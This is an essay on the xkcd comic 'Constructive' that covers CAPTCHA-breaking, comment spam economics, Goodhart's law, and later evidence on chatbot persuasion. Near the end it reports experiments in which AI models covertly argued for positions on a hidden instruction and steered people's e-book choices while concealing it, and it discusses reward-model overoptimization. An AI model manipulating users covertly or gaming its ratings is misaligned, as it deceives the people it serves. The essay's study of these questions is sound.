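# The xkcd comic "Constructive" (2010): spambots that write helpful comments

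## What the comic says, and the spam problem behind it

"Constructive" is the 810th strip of xkcd, Randall Munroe's stick-figure webcomic. In it, a man has built a test to keep spambots out of an online community by asking newcomers to recognise good comments and write some. A friend points out that spammers will eventually build bots that can pass it, and he is delighted. The strip came out on 25 October 2010, according to *sixkcd.json*, a PowerShell Gallery data file that lists the comics in order.

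### The four panels

The comic doesn't name its characters, but readers call the man Cueball and his friend Megan, as does the transcript in a Hugging Face dataset that also includes commentary from the fan wiki explain xkcd. In the first panel, Cueball complains that spammers are "breaking traditional Captchas with AI". A CAPTCHA is an automatic test meant to admit people to a website and block programs, and in 2010 it usually required visitors to type warped letters shown in a picture. Cueball has replaced it with a system that asks users to rate a slate of comments as "Constructive" or "Not constructive". In the second panel, he explains that the users then reply with comments of their own, which other users later rate. In the third, Megan asks what he will do when spammers train their bots to make "automated constructive and helpful comments". In the fourth, a close-up, Cueball answers,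 "Mission. Fucking. Accomplished."

Each xkcd strip also has a title text, a line that appears when the reader rests the mouse on the picture and that often holds a second joke. In the title text of *Constructive*, an unnamed speaker starts to object on behalf of everyone who won't be able to join because they're "terrible at making helpful and constructive co-- ... oh." The speaker breaks off partway through "comments" on noticing that a community might be glad to do without those people. The test no longer separates humans from programs, since it admits helpful bots and keeps out unhelpful humans. The explain xkcd commentary adds a kinder possibility, that such people would learn to write better comments in order to join, which would suit Cueball just as well.

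In Megan's question, spammers train the helpful bots, presumably at their own expense and for their own reasons. Cueball has built only the system that screens comments. The joke depends on this, because he ends up with useful comments from people who never meant to help his site.

Munroe leaves out most of the details needed to build the system. Asking a newcomer to rate comments tests nothing unless the site already has the right rating for some of them, and the panels don't show where those ratings come from. reCAPTCHA, a real service of the time, handled a similar problem by showing visitors two words, one it could already read and one it couldn't, and judging them on the known word alone. Cueball could similarly include comments that trusted members had already rated.

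The second step has a different weakness. Existing users rate a newcomer's comments, and in Megan's scenario those users include the bots. Nobody checks the raters, so a spammer with enough accounts could vote all his own comments constructive unless the site had some way of noticing. A normal CAPTCHA gives a result at once, but Cueball's newcomer is rated "later", so he must either wait for other users' ratings or join on trial. Munroe doesn't say which. The panels also don't show whether the bots' helpful comments include an advert, which is presumably what the spammer wanted to post.

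### How spammers got past CAPTCHAs

The search engine AltaVista put up the first known CAPTCHA in 1997 to stop bots from flooding the form where people submitted web addresses, and spam there fell by 95%, according to the United Nations University. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon gave the idea its name in 2000. As software got better at reading text, designers distorted the letters further, until people couldn't read them either.

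By the usual definition, a CAPTCHA must be easy for humans to solve, easy for a computer to generate and mark, and hard for a computer to solve. Cueball's system hardly fits this definition, because it relies on other users to do the marking and he is happy for computers to pass it.

His complaint about AI was at most half right for 2010. Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010), in *Re: CAPTCHAs*, studied the trade in solved CAPTCHAs as both customers and hired workers. They bought a copy of XRumer, a well-known program for posting spam on forums, for $540. The version released in October 2008 could solve the standard CAPTCHAs of several major forum packages. The makers of those packages then changed their CAPTCHAs, and by mid-2010 XRumer could solve the standard one in only one major package. Another program, written to attack reCAPTCHA, solved 30% of puzzles from early 2008 and 18% of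 those from late 2009, taking 105 seconds per puzzle on a laptop. Humans solved 75 to 90% correctly.

Software also made less financial sense than hiring people. Motoyama and colleagues considered a solver that costs $10,000 to write and works 30% of the time. A solving service would have to run it more than 65 million times before it became cheaper than paying people 50 cents per thousand solutions, and a website could switch to a new CAPTCHA long before then. The owner of one such service, who spoke to them anonymously, had dabbled in automated solving and called it "a big waste of time."

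Spammers mostly paid people to solve CAPTCHAs. In 2007 a worker could get as much as $10 per thousand. By 2010 the common rate was 75 cents, as employers moved the work to wherever labour was cheapest. Customers paid as little as $1 per thousand, and the typical answer came back in 14 seconds. Three weeks after the comic appeared, Krebs on Security (2010) profiled one of these businesses, Captchabot. The researchers estimated that it needed 130 to 200 workers available around the clock. Its owner said most of them lived in Belarus and saw only the puzzles his software had failed to solve. When asked what his customers did with the answers, he mentioned "legal Webspam, like blog comments".

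In the first panel, Munroe has the machines beat the test by getting smarter, but in practice a hired human could pass any test built to stop only machines. Cueball's test wouldn't stop the hired human either, but Cueball would be fine with letting the worker in Belarus in if he wrote decent comments.

### Why anyone bothered

Comment spam is the posting of comments in bulk, usually by a program, to advertise something or plant links. The links were worth money even if nobody clicked on them, because search engines treat a link to a page as a sign that the page is worth finding. A spammer who leaves his shop's address under thousands of blog posts may push the shop up the search results. As Arika Okrent notes in The Week's *11 spam comments that look like drunk thesauruses* (2013), the comment generally only has to sit there with its link.

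Google had tried to make comment spam less profitable years before the comic. Its *Preventing comment spam* (2005) introduced a "nofollow" tag that blog software could add automatically to every link a visitor left, so that Google would give the link no credit in its rankings. WordPress, LiveJournal and several other platforms signed up at once, but the spam continued. Almost five years later, Google's *Hard facts about comment spam* (2009) was still warning beginners about site owners who filled other people's comment fields with links, and about less obvious spammers who wrote "Nice site!" under a commercial user name that linked to their own pages. Graham Cluley's *33 pages of web forum spam* repeated an estimate that about 85 percent of all comments submitted to blogs were spam.

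Part of the reason is that links also brought visitors directly, with or without the tag. Shin, Gupta and Myers, in *The Nuts and Bolts of a Forum Spam Automator* (2011), list direct visits and search ranking as the two things a spammer got from a forum. They add that search engines could discount some of the planted links, but that this did little to keep spam off the forums.

The other part is price. In *Manual spam services*, Dries Buytaert describes workers earning $1 for every thousand CAPTCHAs they solved, and a company selling forty blog comments for $9.99. At those prices, solving a CAPTCHA cost a tenth of a cent, which added less than half a percent to the cost of a 25-cent comment. A test that required spammers to write something worth reading would have cost them much more, at least until bots could write it for them.

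Real comment bots were far less capable than the comic's. In April 2013 Language Log's *Anatomy of a spambot* reproduced part of a template that a spambot had mistakenly posted in full on the programmer Scott Hanselman's blog. The template consisted of flattering sentences with interchangeable synonyms, so the bot could vary its comments by calling a post wonderful, terrific or brilliant. The method often went wrong. One comment that Okrent collected begins "Fulgurous article", probably because a thesaurus had listed "fulgurous", a rare word for flashing like lightning, as a synonym for "brilliant".

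One XRumer feature came closer to Megan's bots. Some forums did not let members post links until they had made five to ten legitimate posts. To get past this rule, XRumer could pick out a question on the forum, search other forums for an answer on the same theme, and post it under the spammer's account. Its makers called this the "antispam" function, and it was still in beta. Shin and colleagues worked from the demonstration version and the documentation to avoid spamming real forums, and they do not report how good the answers were. XRumer could also attach a poll to its own posts inviting other members to rate them, which the researchers thought might make the account look more genuine. So around the time of the comic, somebody was building bots that posted relevant answers and asked for ratings, in order to earn the right to post links.

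### ROBOT9000

Munroe had already tried to improve a community with an automatic rule. In 2008 the xkcd chat channel, on the text-chat network IRC, had grown to about 250 people, and he thought it was drowning in noise. He went through the usual remedies in a post on the xkcd blog. Vetting newcomers meant endless drama over who got in. Moderators bred elitism, and small invitation-only side channels lost the open mixing that he liked about the internet. He approved of letting users rate one another's comments, as the sites Slashdot and reddit did, but thought it worked badly for live chat. Rating by users is also the method that Cueball adopts in the comic two years later, for comments, where Munroe had said it worked. (The comic doesn't mention the chat channel, and the connection is not one that Munroe draws.)

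Randall Munroe decided that in all his favourite chat channels, each line was original and unpredictable. "It didn't necessarily need to be useful, just interesting." So he proposed that nobody should be allowed to say anything that anyone had ever said there before. His friend zigdon, a Perl programmer, wrote the bot, and they named it ROBOT9000 because that was the least original name they could think of. They put it in a sister channel and gave it two years of logs from the main one, about two million lines. It compared each new line with the old ones, ignoring punctuation, capital letters and nicknames, and muted anyone who repeated a line.

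The first mute lasted two seconds, and each further offence quadrupled it. The second offence therefore brought eight seconds and the sixth about 34 minutes, so newcomers could make a few mistakes before the mutes grew long. A chatter's mute time also halved every six hours. Munroe said the channel could go on for at least a decade before running out of sentences became a problem. He also found that losing "yeah" did little harm, since people could usually do without it or else had to say what they agreed with and why.

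The obvious way to cheat was to add random letters to the end of a repeated line. Munroe acknowledged that "the moderator has plenty of holes if you're acting in bad faith," but wrote that anyone doing this had no reason to be in the channel, and that a human banned people who kept it up, like any other spammers. So the rule worked because most people in the channel supported its purpose and a human dealt with the rest, who by definition include spammers. The comment thread under the post has since filled up with random letters, and with at least one remark about Mercedes and electric cars ending in "Chicago website design Yelp".

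After a couple of weeks, with about sixty active chatters, Munroe reported that the experiment was "working beautifully", though he was judging his own invention on a small group of volunteers. He also described the problems. Every new arrival wanted to discuss the rules, and every violation set off a long post-mortem. He and zigdon had also put up a scoreboard showing who was best at talking without a violation, but it "quickly turned into a competition, destroying actual chat". This is a small example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop tracking what it measured once people aim at it. They took the scoreboard down and moved all talk about the rules to a separate channel, and Munroe wrote that everything worked out nicely after that.

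## Whether a bot that writes good comments has beaten the test

Cueball answers Megan in three words, but there is an argument behind them, with three premises:

1. The site wants constructive comments and doesn't care who writes them.
2. Users' ratings show which comments are constructive.
3. A bot can pass only by writing comments of that kind.

If all of this is true, a bot that passes the test has given the site's operators what they wanted, and Cueball has nothing to defend against.

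A website gains nothing when a bot passes an ordinary CAPTCHA. Website owners ask visitors to type out warped letters because people can read them and programs can't, so a right answer is evidence that the visitor is human. Once programs can read the letters too, a right answer is no longer evidence, and the spammer has won. Cueball, by contrast, wants the helpful comments his test asks for, even if a bot writes them.

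Megan helps him by asking about bots that make constructive and helpful comments. His system relies only on users' ratings, so if she had asked about bots whose comments users rate as constructive, his answer would have been a guess.

### Ratings as a proxy

Cueball wants constructive comments, but he can only count ratings. The ratings are a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what he wants, and proxies are subject to Goodhart's law.

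The law began as a half-joke about monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks started setting targets for the money supply to control inflation, and each tended to choose the measure that had so far moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, most severely for the measures the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a statistical pattern usually breaks down once the authorities put pressure on it "for control purposes." He describes this as a humorous throwaway line based on limited observation, and says he never expected people to use it seriously, in an account that a central-banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018).

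The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the best-known wording in *'Improving ratings'*, a 1997 article on audit in British universities: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her example was the upper-second-class degree, which distinguishes students less well as more of them expect to get one. In HEPI's *When university metrics backfire* (2026), a researcher reports that academics and managers adjust their teaching to suit the indicators and respond strategically to student satisfaction systems, sometimes just to survive.

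Stories about Goodhart's law usually end badly, like the one in GreaterWrong's *Goodhart's Law* about a Soviet factory that was graded on the number of shoes it produced and began making tiny ones. In "Constructive", spammers aim for high comment ratings and the site fills up with good comments. This works only because Munroe makes writing a good comment the only way to get a high rating. He doesn't mention Goodhart's law in this strip, but about two thousand strips later he named one after it. In that strip, according to explain xkcd's *2899*, Cueball defines the law and another character proposes a target for the number of metrics that have become targets.

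Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways a proxy can diverge from a goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. They imagine a regulator who can't act on the goal directly and so admits whatever scores above a cut-off on the proxy. They don't discuss the comic, but Cueball is in much the same position, and all four kinds of divergence could affect his test.

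Regressional failure is the mildest variant. A rating reflects a comment's worth plus other things, such as the rater's mood, so anyone who picks the highest-rated comments picks some that were rated highly by luck. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. It also treats this as the easiest variant to overcome, since someone who knows how noisy a measure is can adjust the scores down accordingly.

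Extremal failure is harder to anticipate because it happens outside the range in which anyone has checked the proxy. Among comments by people, length probably goes with knowledge, since few of us write four paragraphs about something we know nothing about, but a bot can write forty. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) applies the four variants to AI models trained on human preferences. It also uses length as an example, since longer answers may be better within the range that people have rated and stop being better beyond it.

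In the causal variant, Cueball's own rule causes the problem. Suppose he notices that comments with a link to a source get good ratings, so he makes links compulsory. People used to add links because they had read something, and that reading made their comments good. Under the new rule, people add links without having read anything.

Adversarial failure requires someone with different aims, which in the comic are the spammers. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's models, the other party knows what the regulator will measure and ties its own aims to the errors in that measure. A spammer could do this by putting adverts only in comments charming enough to pass. Adverts and charm might be unrelated in general, but they would go together among the comments that Cueball lets through. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe the cobra effect, named after a possibly untrue story that the British in India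 paid a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. Cueball rewards helpful answers, so a spammer could post questions from one account and answer them from another.

### What a high rating is worth

In the regressional case, suppose a comment's rating is its value plus its surface appeal, meaning whatever pleases raters without making the comment more useful. Suppose also that the two are independent and that each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. By a formula from Gao and colleagues, the comment's expected value is its rating times the variance of value, divided by the sum of the two variances. A comment rated 3 has an expected value of 3 × 1/2 = 1.5, so on average half its rating comes from appeal. If appeal has a variance of 4 instead, the expected value falls to 3 × 1/5 = 0.6.

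Cueball should still prefer a comment rated 3 to one rated 2. Gao and colleagues note that if nothing else is going wrong, a higher score always means a better result on average. This may not hold if comments with more appeal tend to have less value, as when a commenter flatters the reader instead of answering the question. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) extends the calculation to cases where value and appeal are correlated. If the variance of value is *a*, the variance of appeal is *b* and their covariance is *c*, the multiplier becomes (*a* + *c*)/(*a* + *b* + 2*c*). With *a* = 1, *b* = 4 and *c* = −1.5, the multiplier is −0.25, so a higher rating means a worse comment on average.

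| Value and appeal | Expected value of a comment rated 3 | Chance that it is worse than the average comment |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, equal variance | 1.5 | 2% |
| Independent, appeal has four times the variance | 0.6 | 25% |
| Appeal has four times the variance and comes at the expense of value | −0.75 | 79% |

Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that this reversal can't happen with bell curves if the goal varies more than the error, a result they call "benign" Goodhart. As the cut-off rises, the link between score and goal fades among the items that pass, but the goal keeps improving. On Cueball's site, ratings would hardly help anyone choose between the very best comments, but those comments would still be far better than the rest. This is probably the closest mathematical result to his happy ending.

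The assumption of bell curves also matters. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) finds only a very weak effect when the errors follow a bell curve. But when huge errors are more common than huge differences in the goal, higher scores at the top of the ranking go with lower value. This might happen on a comment site if everybody votes for the occasional joke or outburst.

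### Whether the raters can tell

Worse, raters may like a comment that is clear and polite but wrong, and the person who needed to ask is poorly placed to notice the error. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* lists "How factually accurate is this claim?" among the things the company would like to optimise but that people have to check carefully. Few people check carefully before rating a comment.

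Munroe has made fun of ratings in other strips. Number 301 is a limerick in which Cueball complains that his sarcastic comments on Slashdot keep getting the top score and the label "Insightful". Number 937 is about a tornado-warning app. Its point, according to explain xkcd's article *325*, is that an average gives a five-star review for looks the same weight as a one-star review for a major fault.

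Cueball's best reply is that people also write confident nonsense that raters miss, so the bots only have to be no worse than people. But most people who write nonsense aren't studying which kinds get past the raters. If Megan's spammers train their bots on the ratings, the bots can learn to exploit any mistake raters make regularly, and later experiments found several such mistakes. Cueball would do better to collect some of the ratings a week later, because a reader who has tried the advice on a printer can judge it better than one who has only read it.

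Cueball may not look very hard for mistakes of this kind, since he designed the system and declares victory before any helpful bot has appeared. Goodhart observes that authorities who have set a target often want to show that they have met it, and may tolerate some manipulation to claim success.

A bot might also pass without writing anything good, if other bots rate its comments. Suppose that five random users rate each comment and the majority decides, and that people always reject adverts while the spammer's bots always approve them. If one user in ten is such a bot, an advert gets through slightly less than 1% of the time. With three in ten the figure is 16%, and with five in ten it is 50%. A few bots therefore do little harm, but many would let adverts through, and Cueball sets no limit on how many he would welcome.

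Test comments of known quality would catch bots that approve everything, but not a bot that rates honestly until it recognises a comment from its own side. Cueball could instead count only the votes of members he trusts. That should work, but it is close to having moderators, who in Munroe's view bred elitism.

### Good behaviour as a way to earn an advert

In xkcd's *A-Minus-Minus*, number 325, the character Black Hat sells an office chair on eBay and sends the buyer a bobcat instead. In the title text, Munroe points out that you can do this one time in 30 and still have 97% positive feedback. This is correct to the nearest percent, since 29 out of 30 is 96.7%.

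Suppose that Cueball expels any account whose approval falls below 95%. If raters like all of a bot's other comments, it can post 50 adverts in every thousand comments. If they like only 98% of them, it can post 30. The bot doesn't have to space the adverts out, so it could write 950 helpful comments over several months and then post 50 adverts in an afternoon. The percentage also doesn't limit the total number of adverts. A bot that writes a million comments can include 50,000 and stay at 95%.

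It isn't obvious that Cueball should refuse this deal, which brings him 19 good comments for each advert. For a spammer in 2010, it would have been expensive. One company charged roughly 25 cents a comment for ordinary spam, so 20 comments would have cost about $5, and helpful ones presumably more. The deal becomes attractive to spammers once a bot can write the 19 good comments for almost nothing, as Megan describes.

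Cueball's best defence is to give accounts no credit for their past comments. If every comment has to pass separately, 19 good ones don't help the twentieth get through. This is consistent with the comic, in which users rate comments rather than people, but someone would have to keep rating every comment for as long as the site existed.

Even then, a good comment can contain the promotion itself. A fair rater would pass an accurate answer about a dripping tap that mentions a brand of washer. If ten thousand accurate answers all mention the same brand, they amount to an advertising campaign, which a rater who sees one comment at a time can't detect. Spammers have since tried this on real sites. Readers who got their taps fixed may have lost nothing if the campaign was only for washers, but that is less convincing if the answers all favour the same candidate or medicine.

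### Whether it matters who writes, and how much

Cueball also assumes that it doesn't matter who writes the comments on his site, and on some sites it surely does. The fan commentary in the Hugging Face dataset presents "a thriving community of bots and humans" as something to look forward to. That would be fine for a help forum, but it is odd to want in a place where people go to meet each other. Munroe had run a place like that himself. When crowds arrived to play with ROBOT9000, he reminded them on the xkcd blog that its home was "a social channel" and sent anyone who only wanted to play with the bot to a different channel.

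Cueball can reply that he runs a comment section, where good advice about fixing a printer is useful whoever writes it. That seems right for printers, but a comment like "I had this operation last year and was walking again within a week" helps only if the writer really had the operation. Cueball could answer that the comment is false when a bot writes it, so it isn't constructive and his test should reject it. But his raters couldn't tell from the text that it was false. When people share personal experience, the test therefore has to determine whether the writer is human, which is what a CAPTCHA was meant to do.

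Bots could also post more constructive comments than readers can rate. Munroe wrote in a 2008 post that "Large communities suck", referring to a group of about 250 people. A bot could leave ten thousand comments under a single article. If each comment needs five ratings and a willing reader gives 20 ratings a day, rating them all in one day would take 2,500 readers. Bots could rate the comments instead, but they might vote for one another.

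The natural remedy is to show only the highest-rated comments, which works well in the simplest version of the sum above. With independent bell curves of equal variance, the top-rated of 100 comments has an expected value of about 1.8, and the top-rated of 10,000 about 2.7. Readers would therefore benefit from the extra comments, provided that somebody rated them and huge errors stayed rare. People whose comments fell below the cutoff would gain nothing, and would probably stop writing if nobody ever saw their comments. Cueball would consider that a loss only if he cared who wrote the comments.

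### People who are bad at commenting

If the "terrible" commenters in the xkcd title text are trolls, shutting them out is fair enough. But a writing test also keeps out well-meaning people who find writing difficult, such as someone working in a second language or a beginner who doesn't yet know how to ask a clear question. A help forum needs beginners because they ask the questions. Raters may also mark a comment "Not constructive" because they disagree with it, and the test would then exclude people for holding unpopular views.

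As bots improve, the system could turn away more humans. Raters who have spent a year reading polished comments by bots may well become harder on the clumsy ones that people write, even though "Constructive" is in principle a fixed standard and one user's success doesn't lower another's chances.

In Cueball's defence, ordinary CAPTCHAs exclude people too. Humans got between a tenth and a quarter of them wrong. His test is at least relevant to whether someone is good company, unlike reading warped letters. He could also soften it by letting anyone read and ask questions, and testing only people who want to answer.

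Someone whose comments strangers have marked "Not constructive" may have no idea what to change, whereas a person who fails a CAPTCHA can ask for another picture. The easiest way for the rejected commenter to get in would be to have a bot write the comments, and by Cueball's own argument, he would have to welcome that too.

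## How readers have cited the comic, from comment spam to chatbots

Readers began linking to "Constructive" within days after it appeared and still do, mostly in comments of a sentence or two on other people's posts about spam. Writers on AI alignment seem to have rarely cited it, and Munroe seems not to have explained it publicly.

### The first readers

Joel Hollingsworth's *appropriate comic* (2010) recommended the strip to a permaculture forum while it was still the latest xkcd. Permaculture models farms and gardens on natural ecosystems, and one of its maxims is that the problem is the solution. A gardener with too many slugs, for instance, can keep ducks that eat them. Hollingsworth wrote that the comic treats forum spammers the same way. The comparison fits Cueball's plan fairly well, since he turns a nuisance into a supply of comments, but spammers, unlike slugs, would study his system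 to find out what they could get past it. Nobody on the forum took the idea further, and the thread soon changed subject.

James Joyner, a professor of security studies, reproduced the strip in *Constructive Blog Comments*, a post on Outside the Beltway, and called it "an interesting take". He added the title text after a reader pointed it out. Another reader objected that he had thought the problem with CAPTCHAs was that spammers paid people to break them, which was largely true in 2010. He also described a forum that charged a small sum through PayPal to people who registered with a throwaway email address. A fee works differently from Cueball's test because it charges for every account, however well its owner writes.

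### Stross, Liberman and the "Spamularity"

Two months after the comic, the novelist Charlie Stross predicted something close to Megan's bots in a post of 22 December 2010, which the linguist Mark Liberman quotes at length in Language Log's *The case of the missing spamularity*. Stross expected artificial intelligence, if it was possible at all, to emerge first from spam. Spammers were writing software to disguise adverts as personal messages, and their opponents were writing filters to tell people from programs. In effect, the spammers were trying to pass a Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation, and their opponents were trying to administer one. Each side had a strong incentive to beat the other, so Stross expected both to keep improving. He called the result the "Spamularity", after the singularity, a hypothetical point at which machines outgrow human intelligence.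 Most of what people read online would then be advertising "pretending to be meat", or human.

The February 2004 blog post *Spam Will Lead To Artificial Intelligence* had already outlined the same contest. Spammers had begun to generate text with Markov chains, which choose each word based on the ones just before it, to fool filters that looked only at single words. The post predicted that filters would start to analyse grammar, that spammers would respond with better sentence generators, and that each side would keep forcing the other to improve.

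Liberman objected that spam wasn't getting any better. He reproduced comments that Language Log had just received. One began "hi everyone, my kinfolk is frank", apparently because a program had replaced "name" with a bad synonym. He said he would have given that program a C "out of pity" if a student had handed it in for an undergraduate AI class twenty years earlier. He suspected that spammers gained much more from sending more messages than from writing better ones, and that the improvements they did work on had little to do with sounding human. One of his readers compared spammers to fish, which can lay stupid eggs as long as they lay a lot of them.

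Another reader, Jonathon, posted an "obligatory XKCD link" and remarked that bombarding sites still seemed cheaper than writing "really convincing spam comments". Given that remark, he probably meant "Constructive", although someone else in the thread linked to number 329, a joke about the Turing test. Thomas Westgard didn't mention the comic, but his reasoning came closest to Cueball's. He wrote that once spam is interesting enough and aimed at the right people, we will call it an "information service" instead of spam.

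Liberman (2012) reported in *Another milestone* that the blog's filter had caught its two-millionth spam comment. The second million had taken 152 days, or about 6,579 comments a day, and the Spamularity seemed "as far away as ever." In the first reply, a reader linked to xkcd number 810 as the comic's take on the "Constructive" Spamularity. Ten days later, a commenter on a security blog listed the strip as one of two xkcd strips about CAPTCHAs.

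Language Log would have needed about 1,645 volunteers to put its spam through Cueball's test, assuming five ratings per comment and twenty ratings a day from each volunteer, and nearly all of them would have been reading rubbish. Liberman emptied the filter without checking everything in it, though he knew it had caught a few genuine comments.

He was right about the spam of his time, and it stayed bad for another decade. Stross was right that machines would eventually write convincing messages with adverts inside, but that ability didn't come from the contest with filters. Barry, one of Liberman's commenters, thought a system able to invent its own spam techniques was so hard to build that AI researchers would probably manage it before spammers did. Researchers did build the language models, and spammers only had to start using them. Megan imagines spammers training their own bots, which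 would have been very expensive.

### Bots that are good company

After OpenAI released its language model GPT-3 in 2020, people on discussion forums soon began to worry about spam that nobody could recognise. On one forum where members vote on each other's comments, somebody made Cueball's argument without citing him, saying that members would vote down bad comments and welcome good ones. The same person thought product reviews were in more danger. That seems right, since a review is another kind of comment that depends on who wrote it. The member who had raised the worry replied that a bot could write a lot of borderline comments, some with links meant for search engines. Others expected voters to deal with those too, unless there were enough to swamp the site. Someone also suggested having GPT do the moderating. One member proposed letting a GPT-3 bot answer every new post for a month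 to see what score it earned, but nobody seems to have run the experiment.

Scott Alexander took the idea more seriously in a 2023 essay, *Mostly Skeptical Thoughts On The Chatbot Propaganda Apocalypse*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He was answering the blogger Philosophy Bear, who feared that the rich would control huge numbers of bots and advised readers to log off and organise in person.

In Alexander's "Very Bad Scenario", half of your online friends are secretly bots run by a company or political movement. You have known them for months or years, and "most of their content will be really good." Occasionally, one of them mentions a grandmother who got a COVID vaccine and died instantly. People base their beliefs partly on what their friends seem to believe, so such remarks could do more damage than any number of articles. Such a bot would do very well on Cueball's site, and its good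 comments would make the occasional bad one more persuasive.

Alexander thinks this will happen "to a very limited degree or not at all". Strangers with poor arguments already try to befriend him because he is a well-known blogger, and he says he can block almost all of them out. If blocking people out stopped working, websites could ask for proof of identity or charge for accounts. A propagandist could afford one account but not thousands, much as people on the PayPal forum had reasoned in 2010. Companies would also fear being caught. Alexander writes that if a friend he had talked to every day for a year turned out to be a Pepsi bot, he would never buy another can.

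He adds that governments and other established institutions would be better placed to use such bots than the cranks people usually worry about, so the larger danger may be that bots drown out dissent. But he expects most bots to promote crypto scams, because people rarely change their minds about big political questions, even when their friends pressure them.

His last reason is headed "You Can Solve For The Equilibrium", meaning work out where things settle once everyone has adjusted. He shows a comic from xkcd and another from the webcomic SMBC, and asks, "How seriously should we take these comics?" The xkcd strip is almost certainly "Constructive", since he then discusses the hope that propaganda bots will turn into "model netizens writing good content". He answers that there is little to worry about if chatbots are poor friends and debate partners, and that the better they get, the more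 upside there could be. He declines to guess how that would work because it comes too close to predicting the singularity.

This argument doesn't address Alexander's own worst case, the Very Bad Scenario, in which the bots are dangerous because they are excellent friends. Better bots therefore bring both more benefit and more danger, and the comics address only the benefit. Alexander does say that he is nervous about his conclusion. He recalls that in the early 2000s "we all assumed" that open debate on the internet would let the best arguments win, and he allows that hopes of well-behaved bots may look just as naive by the 2030s.

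He also predicted with 95% confidence that in 2030 fewer than one in ten of his readers would say they had been good friends for over a month with someone who turned out to be a chatbot, or whom they strongly suspected of being one. He was 85% confident that readers' median estimate of what share of the Twitter accounts they follow are secretly chatbots would be 5% or less, and 60% confident that it would be 1% or less.

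### Testing the occasional slipped-in opinion

One of Alexander's premises now looks wrong. He wrote that Alex Berenson, who wrote prolifically against COVID vaccines, was much better at it than he expected chatbots to be "for many years." In June 2026 the UK AI Security Institute released *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which compared AI models with champion debaters and professional political canvassers. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that in nearly 20,000 text conversations on policy issues, the models moved people's views about five points further than the human experts did. They also persuaded people to give more real money to charity.

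But Alexander had argued that propaganda is limited by whether people come across arguments and pay attention to them, not by a shortage of good arguments, and that most people never read even Berenson. Tadepalli likewise finds that AI is superhuman at persuasion in studies, but that there is no evidence of it working outside them.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) came out eight days after Tadepalli's post and tested something very like the Very Bad Scenario. The preregistered experiment randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. The first group used a chatbot that behaved normally except for a hidden instruction to argue against the user's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used the same sort of chatbot without the instruction. The third also used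 an ordinary chatbot, but then had one conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

| | Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | Equivalent on a yes-or-no policy question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

So one open conversation had about ten times the effect of eight weeks of hints. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because the experiments assign people to argue with a chatbot, and a chatbot can't force its users to argue outside an experiment.

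This result favors Cueball, who might get eight weeks of useful comments from a propagandist with almost no propaganda. But it doesn't settle the matter, because the hidden persuader had to wait for its user to bring up the policy, while a bot on a comment site can pick threads where people are already discussing its subject. The participants also knew they were using a chatbot, whereas Alexander's victims think they are hearing about a friend's grandmother, and they hear similar things from half of their other friends. And a small effect can matter if enough people are exposed to it, since a shift of one percentage point among ten million users is 100,000 people.

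Advertising may work better than political persuasion. In another experiment, people browsed a catalogue of real e-books and chose one to keep, while an AI model steered them towards particular titles. The steering changed what people chose, and telling them that a recommendation was sponsored made no significant difference. When the researchers instructed the model to hide what it was doing, people detected it less than 10% of the time. This fits Alexander's guess that the bots would mostly be selling something. People may be easy to sway on this choice because few have firm convictions about which e-book to read next.

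### What moderators have been finding

Comment moderators have less reason for optimism, because they have to read everything. In 2025 a blogger who had moderated online communities for two decades described a new kind of comment spam, almost certainly written by language models. The comments responded to the specific post or photograph and then worked in a link. In one, the commenter described spending an hour in the back garden trying to get a sharp picture of a red flower, then recommended an online game. Spammers once had to pay somebody a few cents for a comment like that, and now they can get it for almost nothing. Moderators also take longer to spot it than older spam, and on Cueball's site that extra work would fall on the raters.

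The same blogger helps run a server on Mastodon, a social network of independently run communities. The server has about six hundred members, who are queer leather enthusiasts, and its sign-up process comes close to Cueball's test. Applicants write a sentence or two about their connection to the scene, and a moderator decides whether to let them in. In almost six years, only a handful of spammers had got through. Then the server received an application with specific interests and warm words about consent. It sounded slightly artificial, but so do some real people, and the moderator approved it. A few hours later, the new member posted an advert for a market research report on graphene batteries.

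Accounts with the same name had applied to other servers, with a different text for each. Even a server with seven users received an application full of enthusiasm for experimental art and weird corners of the internet. The moderators recognized the spam because the spammer had used a research company's initials as the user name every time, a mistake that would be easy to avoid.

Cueball would have done a little better, since his test asks for a useful comment, which he could at least have kept. The Mastodon server asked for evidence of sincerity, which is useless if a bot made it up. But both tests are weak if passing once is enough to get in permanently. The moderator saw no reliable way to turn such applicants away without also turning away real people, and thought that forums like this one might last another five or ten years. The moderator's response, much like Philosophy Bear's advice,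 was to put more effort into meeting people in person. Another Mastodon server charges $50 a year to join, which should deter most spammers but also excludes people who can't afford the fee.

Terence Eden, in *Sneaky spam in conversational replies to blog posts* (2026), describes a trick that needs several bots, or one bot with several names. Three comments appeared under his post about tracking friends' locations. The first summarised the post, the second agreed and compared location sharing to checking casino promotions, and the third replied "Exactly" and continued about privacy. Only the second contained a link, and it lacked the usual "https://" that might have caught his eye. Eden's software blocks a couple of hundred spam comments a day, but it let these through. He thought they were real at first because he was used to spam arriving one comment at a time. Then he noticed that they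 had arrived exactly three minutes apart, from a single internet address in the Philippines.

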